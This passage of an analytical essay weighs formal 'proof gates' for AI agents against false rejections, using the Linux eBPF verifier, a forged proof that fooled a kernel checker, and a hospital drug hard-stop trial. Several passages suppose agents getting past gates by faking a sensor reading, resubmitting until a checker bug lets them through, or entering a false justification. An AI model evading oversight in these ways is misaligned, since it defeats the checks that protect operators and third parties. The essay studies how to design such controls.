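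Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars rover used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover much more than software, because the sequence might encode a new virus or somebody might insert it into a human cell. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effect is to simulate it in a human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

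A simulation also needs an initial state. Dickson notes that by 2024, years of work on mapping a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data and covered about one-millionth of the brain. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint more bluntly, calling the DNA proposal a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro's reply has two parts. In the first, about science, he argues that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers have precise models built on top of it. A proof also does not always need a simulation. For a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the speed and x is the distance from its rest position. So x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings.

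This is a fair correction to the claim that prediction requires simulation, but it helps little with viruses, because biologists know of no simple quantity that stays fixed and separates harmless sequences from harmful ones. Knowing the basic laws also doesn't mean being able to calculate with them. To get from particles to cells, scientists use approximations fitted to experiments, and each approximation is a premise that someone has to vouch for.

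The stronger part of Omohundro's reply is that he and Tegmark never wanted software to determine which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the synthesis machine would make only signed sequences. The mathematical guarantee would cover the machine, including sensors that detect tampering and delete its secret keys. The original wording about designs "provably safe for humans" did suggest the critics' reading, but the narrower proposal is much more practical. Dickson's remaining objection is that a buyer still needs physical inspections to know that the machine matches the one in the proof.

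The signature scheme keeps all the biology out of the proof and leaves it to the board. A laboratory might want to make a fragment of a new virus for a vaccine. A virologist would explain that the fragment codes for one surface protein and can't reproduce. But the board has never seen the sequence, so the machine rejects it, and the laboratory waits while a rival with an ordinary machine starts work that day. Omohundro accepts this. Where nobody can tell what is safe, he wants systems to be very conservative and their creators to be responsible for showing safety. The delay seems justified for DNA synthesis, since a single false acceptance could start an epidemic. But it most affects new sequences, which researchers most need to make.

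AI may shrink the problem, but probably unevenly. Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. Dickson had already accepted that provers would improve, but he thought building the models and gathering the data would remain slow. He expected AI with only human-level ability to help little with that work, because experts have already spent millions of hours on it. How long the problem lasts therefore depends on whether AI becomes as useful in the laboratory as in mathematics.

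### Honest advice

Some actions are beneficial only because of what they communicate. A woman asks an AI agent whether to put her savings into her brother's restaurant. The agent has seen the accounts and thinks the restaurant will probably fail. A good adviser would tell her so kindly, without pretending to be certain. If the specification requires messages to be honest and not manipulative, the agent has to prove that its answer is both.

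Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, are unusually explicit about why their own method can't do this. They verify the software layer between an AI and the outside world. The AI can act only by choosing from a fixed menu of typed actions, each with set fields to fill in, such as a file name or a recipient. Their proof makes no assumption about how the AI chooses. It shows that whatever the AI picks, the layer produces only permitted effects. They express a policy as a condition

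Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before the action, the action a, the resulting event e and the state s′ afterwards. In their demonstration on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, the policy let the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. A machine-checked proof covered every action that the AI could choose.

The woman's message would be an action with a recipient and a text. Her bank or her lawyer could write a policy on the recipient, the length and even particular words in the text. But Moon and Varshney state that truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation require interpreting what the AI's output means, and their framework discards that meaning by design. A policy on recipient and length therefore either allows both an honest warning and a flattering lie or blocks both.

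An approved list of phrases would help with routine messages, such as a notice that an investment can lose money, but she would learn nothing from it about this restaurant. A panel of human or AI judges could certify the message, but as usual the proof would show only what the judges decided, not whether they were right. Moon and Varshney would pair their guarantee with statistical tools. One they cite, C³LLM, calculates confidence limits on how often a chatbot fails over a whole conversation, much as the clinic did for its drug. Such a limit describes an average over a chosen set of conversations, so it can't certify this particular piece of advice, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure.

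Dickson adds that true information can mislead, as when a genuine photograph appears in the wrong context. A list of true statements would therefore not be enough to define honesty, and what counts as tactful depends even more on the listener.

### A night that nobody planned for

A company allows its building-management agent to pay only approved suppliers. On a public holiday, a pipe bursts above the archive. The approved plumber doesn't answer, but another can be there in twenty minutes for €300. A caretaker would hire the second plumber immediately and explain later. The agent can't prove that this payment is allowed, because the second plumber isn't on the approved list.

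The rule is exact and the axioms leave out no condition, but the rule is wrong for the situation. Its writers wanted to prevent fraud and did not think about floods. Better evidence won't help the agent, since the statement it has to prove is false.

The company can add an exception that permits payments of up to €500 to any licensed plumber while a water sensor reports a leak. This would have saved the archive, but it depends on the sensor being right and gives a dishonest agent a reason to fake a leak reading. It also doesn't cover other unforeseen emergencies, such as a failed boiler in January. A general clause that permits whatever is "reasonable in an emergency" would cover both cases, but it would bring back a word that the language can't define.

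Unforeseen situations can also produce false acceptances. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications from a template and tried the method on a document-retrieval agent whose important actions had no corresponding fields in the template. When the model could see the agent's code, it left the template's fields empty. The safety condition then applied to an empty set of events, so it was automatically true. The proof succeeded, all three quality checks passed, and nothing monitored the retrieval. Moon and Varshney conclude that the method needs another check for conditions that are true only because they apply to no events. When the vocabulary doesn't fit the situation, a rejection at least alerts someone to the problem.

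### Are these the actions people would miss most?

When people can state exactly what makes an action right, ordinary software can often do the job already. They turn to AI for tasks where they can't, so requiring a formal justification for every action would arguably block the work they bought the system to do.

The argument conflates what makes an action valuable with what makes it safe. However much tacit skill an agent uses to choose the best printing firm, the gate only has to add up the payments. Moon and Varshney point out that many of the worst things an agent could do are easy to describe: sending out confidential data, making irreversible payments, deleting files, and tampering with its own monitoring. A specification that forbids only these would allow the honest advice without checking whether it is honest.

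That escape gives up protection against harmful advice and depends on a narrow menu of actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the menu includes a general command line, from which the agent can run almost anything, the guarantee covers only what someone can prove about the command line. Agents with such broad access can also take on the widest range of work.

Direct evidence on value is scarce. The nurses' study is suggestive because the alarms were rare and important. The 492 possible deteriorations amounted to about 1.6% of patient-shifts, and most were real. But the study covered one hospital and involved no proof gate. Legal disputes can make hard cases seem more common than they are. According to Schauer, Hart complained that scholars who stressed the law's uncertainty had mistaken the hard cases that reach appeal courts for the law's everyday operation. Skates and memorial trucks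 are memorable because they are hard cases too, but most applications of most rules are routine.

The false rejection rate, the share of good actions that a gate rejects, is a poor guide to cost when the rejected actions are worth much more than the others. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 good actions, of which 985 are routine and worth €1 each, while 15 depend on judgement and are worth €100 each. A gate that rejects only those 15 has a false rejection rate of 1.5%, but it loses €1,500 of the €2,485 that the agent could have earned, or about 60%.

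## The Linux kernel's checker for added programs

The Linux operating system has been rejecting some safe programs since 2014, and its developers have publicly documented the problems this causes them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, disks and network connections, so a mistake in its code can crash the whole machine. A system called eBPF lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or log suspicious activity. A part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program first, and the kernel loads the program only if the verifier can establish that it is safe.

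Safety here means only that a program stays within the memory it may use, releases any lock it takes, fits in the kernel's small working stack, and finishes. The programmer supplies no proof. The verifier follows the paths through the program to search for a justification itself, so it does both the searching and the checking, which a proof gate separates.

### How ranges lose information

The verifier can't try every input, so for each value it records a range and which binary digits are certainly 0 or 1. It does not record how one value depends on another.

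*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes u bytes at the start, then at most 800 − u bytes after them, so it can never write past byte 800. The verifier records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, concludes that the second write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

A range can also make the verifier follow a path that no run could take. Sun (2025), in the patch message *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, shows this with a program that starts from a random 32-bit number:

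1. The program copies the number's sign digit into all 32 positions. The result is −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
2. It keeps only the digits that are also 1 in −134, which leaves either −134 or 0.
3. If the result is greater than −1, the program exits, so only −134 continues.
4. If the result is anything other than −136, the program exits, so −134 leaves here too.

The next instruction would read a storage slot that the program never filled, which is forbidden, but no run reaches it. After step 1, the verifier has the right range, from −1 to 0. At step 2, it stops tracking that all 32 digits are equal and treats each digit that −134 leaves open as if it could be 0 or 1 independently of the others. After step 3, it therefore allows for many negative numbers up to −134, including −136. The verifier follows the impossible path, finds the forbidden read and rejects the program.

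These rejections come from approximation, as with the cap on each hotel night in the travel budget. Both programs are short and have no loops, so an exact method can determine whether each is safe. The theorem that every sound gate rejects some safe programs therefore doesn't explain the rejections.

### What developers did about 72 rejections

In *Rex* (2025), Jia, Qin and colleagues studied the work that such rejections cause. They searched the histories of three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for code changes (commits) that dealt with verifier problems, and inspected the results by hand. They found 72 such commits. In every one, the verifier had rejected an original program that was safe. They sorted the workarounds as follows.

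| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split a program into smaller ones or simplified it to fit the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steered the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rearranged code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote standard functions | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, apparently because the researchers also included two problems from other projects. One of these was BMC, a cache inside the kernel that speeds up the data store Memcached. It needed only two programs, one for incoming traffic and one for outgoing, but its developers split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limit on complexity. This made BMC harder to maintain and slowed it down wherever one part had to pass data to the next. The developers also had to restrict the size of the data that the cache could handle, so the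 rejection reduced what users could do as well as taking up developers' time. Kernel developers have since raised the limit.

Getting the compiler to produce code that the verifier accepts can take even more specialised knowledge. Cilium, a networking project, read a memory address from a field that the kernel declares as a 32-bit number. The source code contained no error, but the compiler moved the value with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then stopped treating it as an address. The developers replaced an ordinary line of C with hand-written assembly to prevent this.

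The error messages often don't help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that 47% returned only a generic error code. One message could have as many as nine causes. Even after a company fixes its program, a kernel upgrade may lead to a new rejection without any further change to the program. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernel versions can break eBPF programs that used to work.

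The Rex study measures this labour only roughly. It counts commits, and one commit may represent ten minutes of work or two weeks. Its keyword search misses repairs described in other words, as well as programs that developers gave up on or never tried to write. The study didn't count the programs that passed at the first attempt or that the verifier rightly rejected, so the 72 cases don't yield a false rejection rate. The researchers were also presenting a replacement for the verifier, which gave them a reason to look for its failures. Still, the commits are public, come from widely used projects, and show skilled people repeatedly changing correct programs only to get the verifier to accept them.

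### Asking for a proof only when the check fails

Sun's patches would let the kernel accept many of these programs without trusting anyone new. The design, called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), leaves the verifier in place and asks for a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. In the example with −136, it works like this:

1. On reaching the forbidden read, the verifier pauses and traces back to the instructions that led there.
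2. It goes through those instructions again and records exact formulas instead of ranges. If s is the random number, the value at the end is t = (s >> 31) & −134, where >> 31 copies the sign digit and & keeps the digits that both numbers share.
3. It states what would have to be true for a run to take this path, namely t ≤ −1 and t = −136.
4. It sends this condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel. There a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a formula, establishes that no s satisfies the condition and writes a proof. In this case the proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.
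5. A checker in the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of 50 rules. If every step follows, the verifier drops the impossible path and carries on.

In general, if P describes the path and C is the safety condition that the verifier could not confirm, the proof has to show that

P ∧ ¬C

can never be true, meaning that no run takes the path and breaks the condition. As with the payment gate, the gate forms the statement itself. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code that nobody has to trust, while the checker has about 5,000.

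Necula and Lee applied the same division of labour to network filters in 1996, but they required a proof for every program. According to Cai and colleagues, a later attempt to do the same for eBPF ended after the proofs turned out to be very large. BCF avoids most of that overhead because it uses proofs only where the lightweight analysis falls short.

In Sun's tests, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes. The largest took up to about three seconds to check, but when Cai and colleagues later timed the checker inside the kernel, 98.6% of proofs took about 12 to 13 millionths of a second.

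Alexei Starovoitov, one of the kernel developers who maintain eBPF, replied to the patch message by asking why Sun's public collection held about 1,500 files when the results covered 512 (Starovoitov, 2025). He had looked at many of the failures and found them similar, and he wanted to know which gaps in the verifier they revealed beyond the three that Sun's paper described.

Sun answered that the collection held 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source code with different settings. He said that 512 remained after removing those that the verifier had processed in the same way. He had sorted the failures only roughly, by error message. In a second reply, he described further patterns but conceded that many cases had similar causes, which he attributed to finding them by recompiling the same source.

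Recompiling existing programs is a good way to find safe programs that the verifier rejects, but developers already write with the verifier in mind. The sample probably contains few programs of the ambitious kind that they never attempted, and the 79% figure could be quite different for those.

Starovoitov's question about specific gaps also matters in practice because, if a few patterns cause most rejections, maintainers can extend the verifier to handle those patterns and do without a proof system. They are wary of adding code for rare cases. In a discussion of another patch that month, *Detect empty intersection between tnum and ranges*, a developer was reluctant to add logic that doesn't help "real" programs.

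### The small checker had bugs too

The case for proof gates depends on a checker small enough to trust. When Cai and colleagues tried to prove BCF's checker correct, they found 13 bugs in it. The checker left some proof steps unchecked. It also used a rule about comparing products that is valid in ordinary arithmetic but not in computer arithmetic. In eight-bit arithmetic, where numbers run from −128 to 127, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. Because of this wraparound, the rule could produce a false statement, and a proof can derive anything from one false statement. Cai and colleagues built a forged 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any condition. An attacker could have used it to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

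The researchers then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. Keel rejects the forgeries, loads the same 1,226 of the 1,588 files as the old checker, and checks them faster. The repair therefore caused no new false rejections in that collection. The part of the proof that connects the C code to its specification is 52,398 lines long, and the researchers used the AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write it. Without such tools, few projects could produce this much proof for a checker of a few thousand lines.

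### What kernel developers turned to instead

Sun presented the idea to kernel developers in 2024 and posted the patches in November 2025 as a request for comments. The patches do not appear to have entered the kernel. The archived discussion from early 2026 contains Starovoitov's questions and Sun's answers, but no full review. The agenda of bpfconf (2026), the eBPF developers' meeting in Zagreb that May, had sessions on loops and on impossible branches but none on the patches. In November, Cai and colleagues still had to apply the patches to a kernel themselves for their tests.

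Work on separating search from checking continues. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, a talk proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, Fink (2026) wrote that the kernel still does both. Fink's group had a prototype, covering a subset of eBPF, in which an outside program supplies facts about each loop and the kernel only confirms them. Fink called the shared safety policy a central design problem because it has to change whenever the kernel's interfaces do.

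Starovoitov proposed another direction in Zagreb. Alden (2026) reports in *BPF in the agentic era* that Starovoitov called the verifier's error messages "insane" and said eBPF had to change because AI coding agents work best with quick, clear feedback. He wanted the verifier to accept ordinary programs in Rust, a language whose compiler catches most memory errors, and promised that within a few months there would be "no fighting the verifier anymore" for Rust programmers. The kernel would keep the verifier and add run-time checks where the verifier could not establish safety in advance.

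Another of Sun's examples shows how a run-time check could help. A program confirms that a number is at most 499, then uses a copy of it to pick a byte from a table of 501. The verifier does not apply that limit to the copy, so it allows for positions up to 511. A second comparison just before the access would rule out positions beyond the table. This check would never fail in practice, and it would add an instruction or two to each access. The eBPF Foundation describes a tool called ePass that automates such repairs. When the verifier rejects a program, ePass modifies and resubmits it until the program passes or the tool reaches its retry limit.

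### Why people put up with the rejections

eBPF became the standard way to extend the Linux kernel despite all this. The older alternative is the kernel module, which can do anything the kernel can. No verifier limits its size or its loops, so it never suffers a false rejection, but a simple programming error in it can bring down the machine. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, are severe critics of the verifier, yet they put the promise of safety at the centre of eBPF's appeal.

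The people who choose between these options also suffer the consequences. If a module crashes a company's servers, the company loses business that day, so it has a selfish reason to prefer the checker. Rejections mostly burden specialist programmers before a product ships, and the customers who install it rarely notice them. Users also accept slower code. In a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference (LPC, 2026), eBPF code ran 1.7 to 2.1 times slower than the same code compiled natively, across 27 small tests, partly because the designers had kept the instructions easy to verify.

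The maintainers also loosened limits that caused problems. Wu, Feng and colleagues recount in *VEP* (2025) that the kernel raised its limit from 4,096 instructions per program to one million, and later began to accept loops with a fixed bound. Each change let more good programs through, and the verifier still checked them.

Another concession, letting eBPF programs call helper functions, weakened the verifier's protection. Helpers are ordinary kernel code that the verifier does not examine. Developers who couldn't get a complex operation past the verifier could ask for a helper that performed it. Jia, Sahu and colleagues counted 249 helpers in a 2022 kernel, with about 50 more added every two years. They found 18 security-related bugs in helpers over 2021 and 2022, and 22 in the verifier itself. They also used helpers to write a program that passed the verifier and crashed the kernel, and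 another that ran for 800 seconds, although the verifier is supposed to guarantee that programs finish.

The helpers are a warning for any proof gate. Users stayed rather than leaving for an ungated competitor, but the demand for more capable programs led to unverified routes through the gate. Each new helper would have improved a count of users or of false rejections, while the guarantee covered less and less of what the programs did.

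### Rex and the choice to stop programs while they run

Jia, Qin and colleagues built Rex, which removes the verifier. Programmers write extensions in a restricted form of Rust, without the language's usual exceptions to its safety rules. The compiler, which runs outside the kernel, checks memory use and types. While the program runs, Rex checks properties that are hard to establish in advance. It stops a program that reads past the end of a list or uses too much of the stack, and a timer interrupts any program that runs too long.

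eBPF's verifier must prove in advance that a program will finish, so it rejects some programs that would have finished. Rex lets programs start without this proof and uses a timer to interrupt only those that overrun. The researchers rewrote the BMC cache in Rex, which made the code simpler, and their tests showed no loss of speed compared with eBPF.

In return, users have to trust the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier. A program can also fail while running, where eBPF would have refused to load it. When that happens, Rex releases the kernel resources the program held and removes it, together with any other extensions that share its data. The kernel keeps running, but a company may lose its traffic filter while it is in use. Jia, Qin and colleagues accept that simple programs can stay with eBPF and recommend Rex for large, complex ones, where false rejections are the biggest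 problem.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

BCF's approach of running the simple check first suits an AI agent well. A payment gate could first apply the simple cap of €600 per hotel night and require a proof about the total only when a booking exceeds it. Most bookings would then need no proof, and the agent could still book the €900 night by supplying one.

Agents may also take over much of the labour described in the Rex study, since rewriting a program until it passes is tedious work with a clear test of success. The evidence so far is mixed. Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 rejected programs to repair, and the models fixed between 0% and 37% of them at the first attempt. A tool that located where the verifier had lost information about the program raised the rate by 11 to 21 percentage points. Starovoitov said in Zagreb that eBPF was the only kind of programming where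 he had seen language models give up. Borkmann and Fastabend, who are also kernel developers, are more hopeful. In *shirudo* (2026), they propose using eBPF for urgent security patches and see an AI agent working closely with a human operator as the natural author of those patches.

An agent that keeps rewriting its program until the gate accepts it tests the gate harder than a human programmer does, and may arrive, by chance or design, at a version that exploits a bug like those in BCF's checker. Linux largely avoids this problem by restricting who may load programs. The kernel and the major distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users do so, and Jia, Qin and colleagues describe eBPF's safety model as protection against mistakes by trusted administrators. A proof gate for AI is supposed to work even when nobody trusts the agent, so it needs a checker at least as solid as Keel.

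A company that runs eBPF also has more reason to tolerate false rejections than an AI agent's owner does. A kernel crash harms the server's owner, but when an agent sends a misleading message or leaks a stranger's data, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in choosing the agent.

Finally, eBPF's rules concern only what a program does inside the machine. The verifier does not check whether a traffic filter blocks the right traffic, so its specification needs no words like "decent" or "deteriorating". A programmer can nearly always find another way to write the same safe program, as BMC's developers did when they split their cache into seven programs. But the nurse's impression that a patient doesn't look right can't be restated in terms of pulse and temperature, so an agent could resubmit that request repeatedly without getting closer to a proof.

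## A hospital system that blocked a dangerous drug combination

When the Linux verifier rejects a safe program, a programmer usually loses time, but a false rejection in a hospital can leave a patient without a needed drug for days. Brian Strom, a physician and epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues found this happening in a randomized trial they ran in 2006 and 2007 and published in 2010. The trial tested one fixed rule in the software that doctors use to order drugs, and involved no AI or proofs. The researchers looked for both the orders the rule had stopped and the patients it had harmed.

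### Two drugs that some patients need together

The rule concerned warfarin, which thins the blood to prevent clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP-SMX). *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a review of such interactions, describes two ways TMP-SMX is thought to strengthen warfarin. It inhibits an enzyme that helps break warfarin down, and it disrupts gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which blood needs to clot. In one study of people aged 65 or older who took warfarin long-term, those who also took TMP-SMX had 2.7 times the odds of being hospitalized with bleeding.

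Software vendors list a huge number of drug interactions, most of which matter little in practice. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this interaction one of the "very, very few" that research had shown to matter. That made it one of the best candidates a hospital could find for a fixed rule.

Yet some patients need both drugs. TMP-SMX is the best treatment for certain serious infections, and people with weakened immune systems, such as some HIV patients, take it to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a dangerous lung infection. If such a patient also needs warfarin, withholding either drug is risky. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year received both.

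When a clinician ordered the two drugs together, a hospital pharmacist used to phone to warn about bleeding, but some clinicians kept prescribing the pair. Strom's team replaced the call with a "nearly hard stop". The software blocked any order for one drug if the patient was already on the other, and any order for both at once. Its pop-up window described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

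Clinicians could get around the block in two ways. They could enter Pneumocystis prevention as the reason for the antibiotic, which the software accepted without involving anyone else. For any other reason, they had to phone the pharmacy, so this human fallback worked only if the clinician called.

### The trial and its early end

The hospital's ethics board objected to the trial at first. It seemed obvious that the block would work, so denying it to half the clinicians looked unethical. The board eventually agreed on the condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

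The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the block or to the usual phone call. Over six months, the clinicians ordered one of the two drugs 8,826 times. The researchers analysed 342 alerts. Of these, 194 appeared on screens in the block group, and the other 148 were silent alerts marking when a clinician in the control group would have seen one.

The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had set off the alert. The rate was 57.2% with the block (111 of 194) and 13.5% without it (20 of 148). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but a difference remained at the end.

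The monthly checks also found four patients whose treatment the block had disrupted. One waited three days for TMP-SMX, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the TMP-SMX meant to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the danger serious enough to stop the trial early and withdraw the block for everyone.

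In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom said the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted partway through an order and never called the pharmacy. These patients may well have qualified for the exception, but nobody requested it.

### How many of the blocked orders were good?

The 57.2% figure counts some false rejections as successes, so it does not measure how often clinicians made good decisions. A clinician who realised that the combination was dangerous and dropped it counted as a success, but so did one who urgently needed the drug, meant to phone the pharmacy and forgot.

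The measure can also count successes as failures. The pop-up's instructions let a clinician who wanted warfarin for a patient on TMP-SMX stop the antibiotic and then order the warfarin. A clinician who did this within ten minutes would avoid the dangerous combination but still count as a failure. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 quick reorders in the group with the block were for warfarin, so this could affect the results considerably. A pop-up also appears at once, while a pharmacist's call may take longer than ten minutes to come, which could make the calls look less effective than they were.

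The trial gives only a range for the false rejection rate, because nobody reviewed every blocked order to find out whether the patient needed it. Clinicians in the group with the block placed 4,203 orders for either drug. Assuming nearly all of these were sensible, the rate is about 0.1% if only the four known cases were false rejections, and about 4.6% if all 194 blocked orders were good.

Either figure would look tolerable in a monthly report, because most of those orders were for patients who needed only one of the drugs. But for patients who needed both, the software initially blocked 100% of the orders that clinicians placed through it. Whether a blocked order could then go through depended on the two exceptions. Clinicians used the Pneumocystis exception only seven times during the trial.

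The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, so the four known cases represent about 8% of the patients. With so few patients, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

The trial provides even less evidence on whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this, and write that finding out would require checking the records of patients who received both drugs to see who bled. The trial was also far too small to detect a difference. If taking both drugs raised the chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%, keeping all 52 patients off the combination would have prevented about one bleed. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, argued that the patients who waited for TMP-SMX faced a greater risk from the delay than from the interaction, but this doesn't show whether the block did more good than harm for the other 50.

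The ethics board did not have these answers either when it stopped the trial. It could identify four patients whose treatment had gone wrong because of the block, but not any patients the block had saved from a bleed. Anyone who runs a proof gate can expect the same imbalance. People complain when the gate wrongly rejects an action they needed, but a prevented disaster usually leaves no trace, so a gate can lose support even when it does more good than harm.

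### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Most hospital software avoids such delays by using soft alerts, which a clinician can dismiss with a click or a brief reason. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. An earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%.

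Overriding an alert can be justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which experts judged whether overrides were appropriate. For drug interactions, the experts approved anywhere from 0% to 95% of overrides, depending on the study. Common reasons for overriding were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Where most overrides of an alert are justified, replacing it with a hard stop would mostly block good prescriptions.

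Frequent false alarms make people more likely to ignore real ones, a problem researchers call alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the ones that could have prevented harm. Software users who approve one permission request after another can fall into the same habit.

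Soft alerts can still help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, including Strom's trial, and 58 reported better prescribing. Only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. Alerts about drug interactions did worse than most other kinds, with improvements in five of the ten studies that examined them separately.

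A stricter review published the same month is less encouraging. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, included only studies that compared interaction alerts with similar care without them and followed patients forward in time. They found eight, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. Both reviews can be right, because better prescribing may not make patients healthier, but the second is the better guide to interaction alerts.

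### What happens when nobody answers

A hospital in Shanghai used three levels of strictness side by side, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that its software flagged in 2024. The levels produced very different results:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
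|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The comparison was not randomized. The hospital assigned different kinds of error to different levels, and doctors may be more willing to correct a wrong dose than to reconsider a diagnosis. But the gap between 1% and 97% is probably too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

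As a human fallback at the middle level, the software sent a prescription to a pharmacist if the doctor gave a reason for keeping it and a pharmacist was online. Pharmacists reached a decision on 1,089 prescriptions and approved 868 of them (80%), agreeing with the doctor over the rule. However, these cases were a tiny and unrepresentative part of the total, and the study did not follow patients to see who was right.

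The pharmacists in Shanghai had 30 seconds to respond to each prescription sent to them. If they didn't, it went through, which happened in roughly a fifth of cases. In Philadelphia, an order stayed blocked until the clinician phoned. A distracted pharmacist in Shanghai could therefore let a bad prescription through, while a distracted doctor in Philadelphia could leave a patient without treatment.

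After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals continued to rely on pharmacists' calls. That system makes pharmacists, whose job is to check prescriptions, responsible for starting the conversation, instead of busy doctors who have already moved on to other patients. It takes more of pharmacists' time, and the trial suggests that it stops fewer dangerous orders.

### When a block is justified

Strom told International Business Times that hospitals should still use hard stops, but "extremely judiciously", in situations where there is no alternative. Strom's example was a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. Strom also thought a simpler override process might reduce the delays.

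The two cases differ more in how often patients urgently need an exception than in how severe the harm is, since bleeding from warfarin can also be grave. Some patients on warfarin urgently need TMP-SMX, but hardly any pregnant woman urgently needs an acne drug, and waiting would do her little harm if the block is wrong. A hospital deciding where to place hard stops therefore has to consider how often the rule would block a good order and how quickly the patient would suffer without the drug, as well as how severe the harm is that the rule is meant to prevent.

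Clinicians also seem to accept blocks more readily when they are rare. One study in a review of hard stops, quoted by TechTarget, attributed clinicians' acceptance to how seldom the blocks appeared. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), found that the evidence favours blocks over soft warnings for changing how clinicians prescribe drugs that affect clotting. It also found that studies generally report benefits or harms but not both, which makes the net effect hard to estimate. Strom's trial is unusual because it examined both.

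### What a proof gate would do differently

The Philadelphia software matched two drug names against a patient's record and accepted only the one justification its designers had built in. A proof gate could accept more, because its specification might allow the combination if the clinician also reduces the warfarin dose and orders frequent clotting tests. A program could easily prove that an order meets those conditions. The gate could then check "will monitor", one of the most common reasons for dismissing an alert. But the proof would show only that someone had ordered the tests, and a patient with an "urgent need" outside the listed conditions would still have to wait for a person to review the order.

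A more expressive rule can also contain errors that no proof would reveal. In Shanghai, doctors kept prescribing young children twice the recommended dose of a nasal spray. The ordering software used "2" to mean two sprays in each nostril, but the checking software treated it as two sprays in total, which was the correct dose for a child. The checker flagged two to four such prescriptions a month until pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, then flagged 3,022 in May. A proof gate with the same mistaken premise would have accepted a valid proof for each overdose.

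The other difference is who proposes the action. The Philadelphia clinicians had medical training, could examine the patient and were answerable for the result, so a rejected order often came from someone with a good reason for it. There is less assurance that an AI agent has a good reason for a rejected request, which strengthens the case for blocking it. On the other hand, an agent can be programmed to phone the pharmacy after every rejection, which might have avoided the delays that ended the trial. But the pharmacist would then have to review all of the agent's bad requests along with the good ones, and pharmacists can get alert fatigue too. The software also had no way to check whether a stated reason was true, so an agent could learn to type "Pneumocystis prevention" to get any order through.

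## Rust's compiler and its marked exceptions

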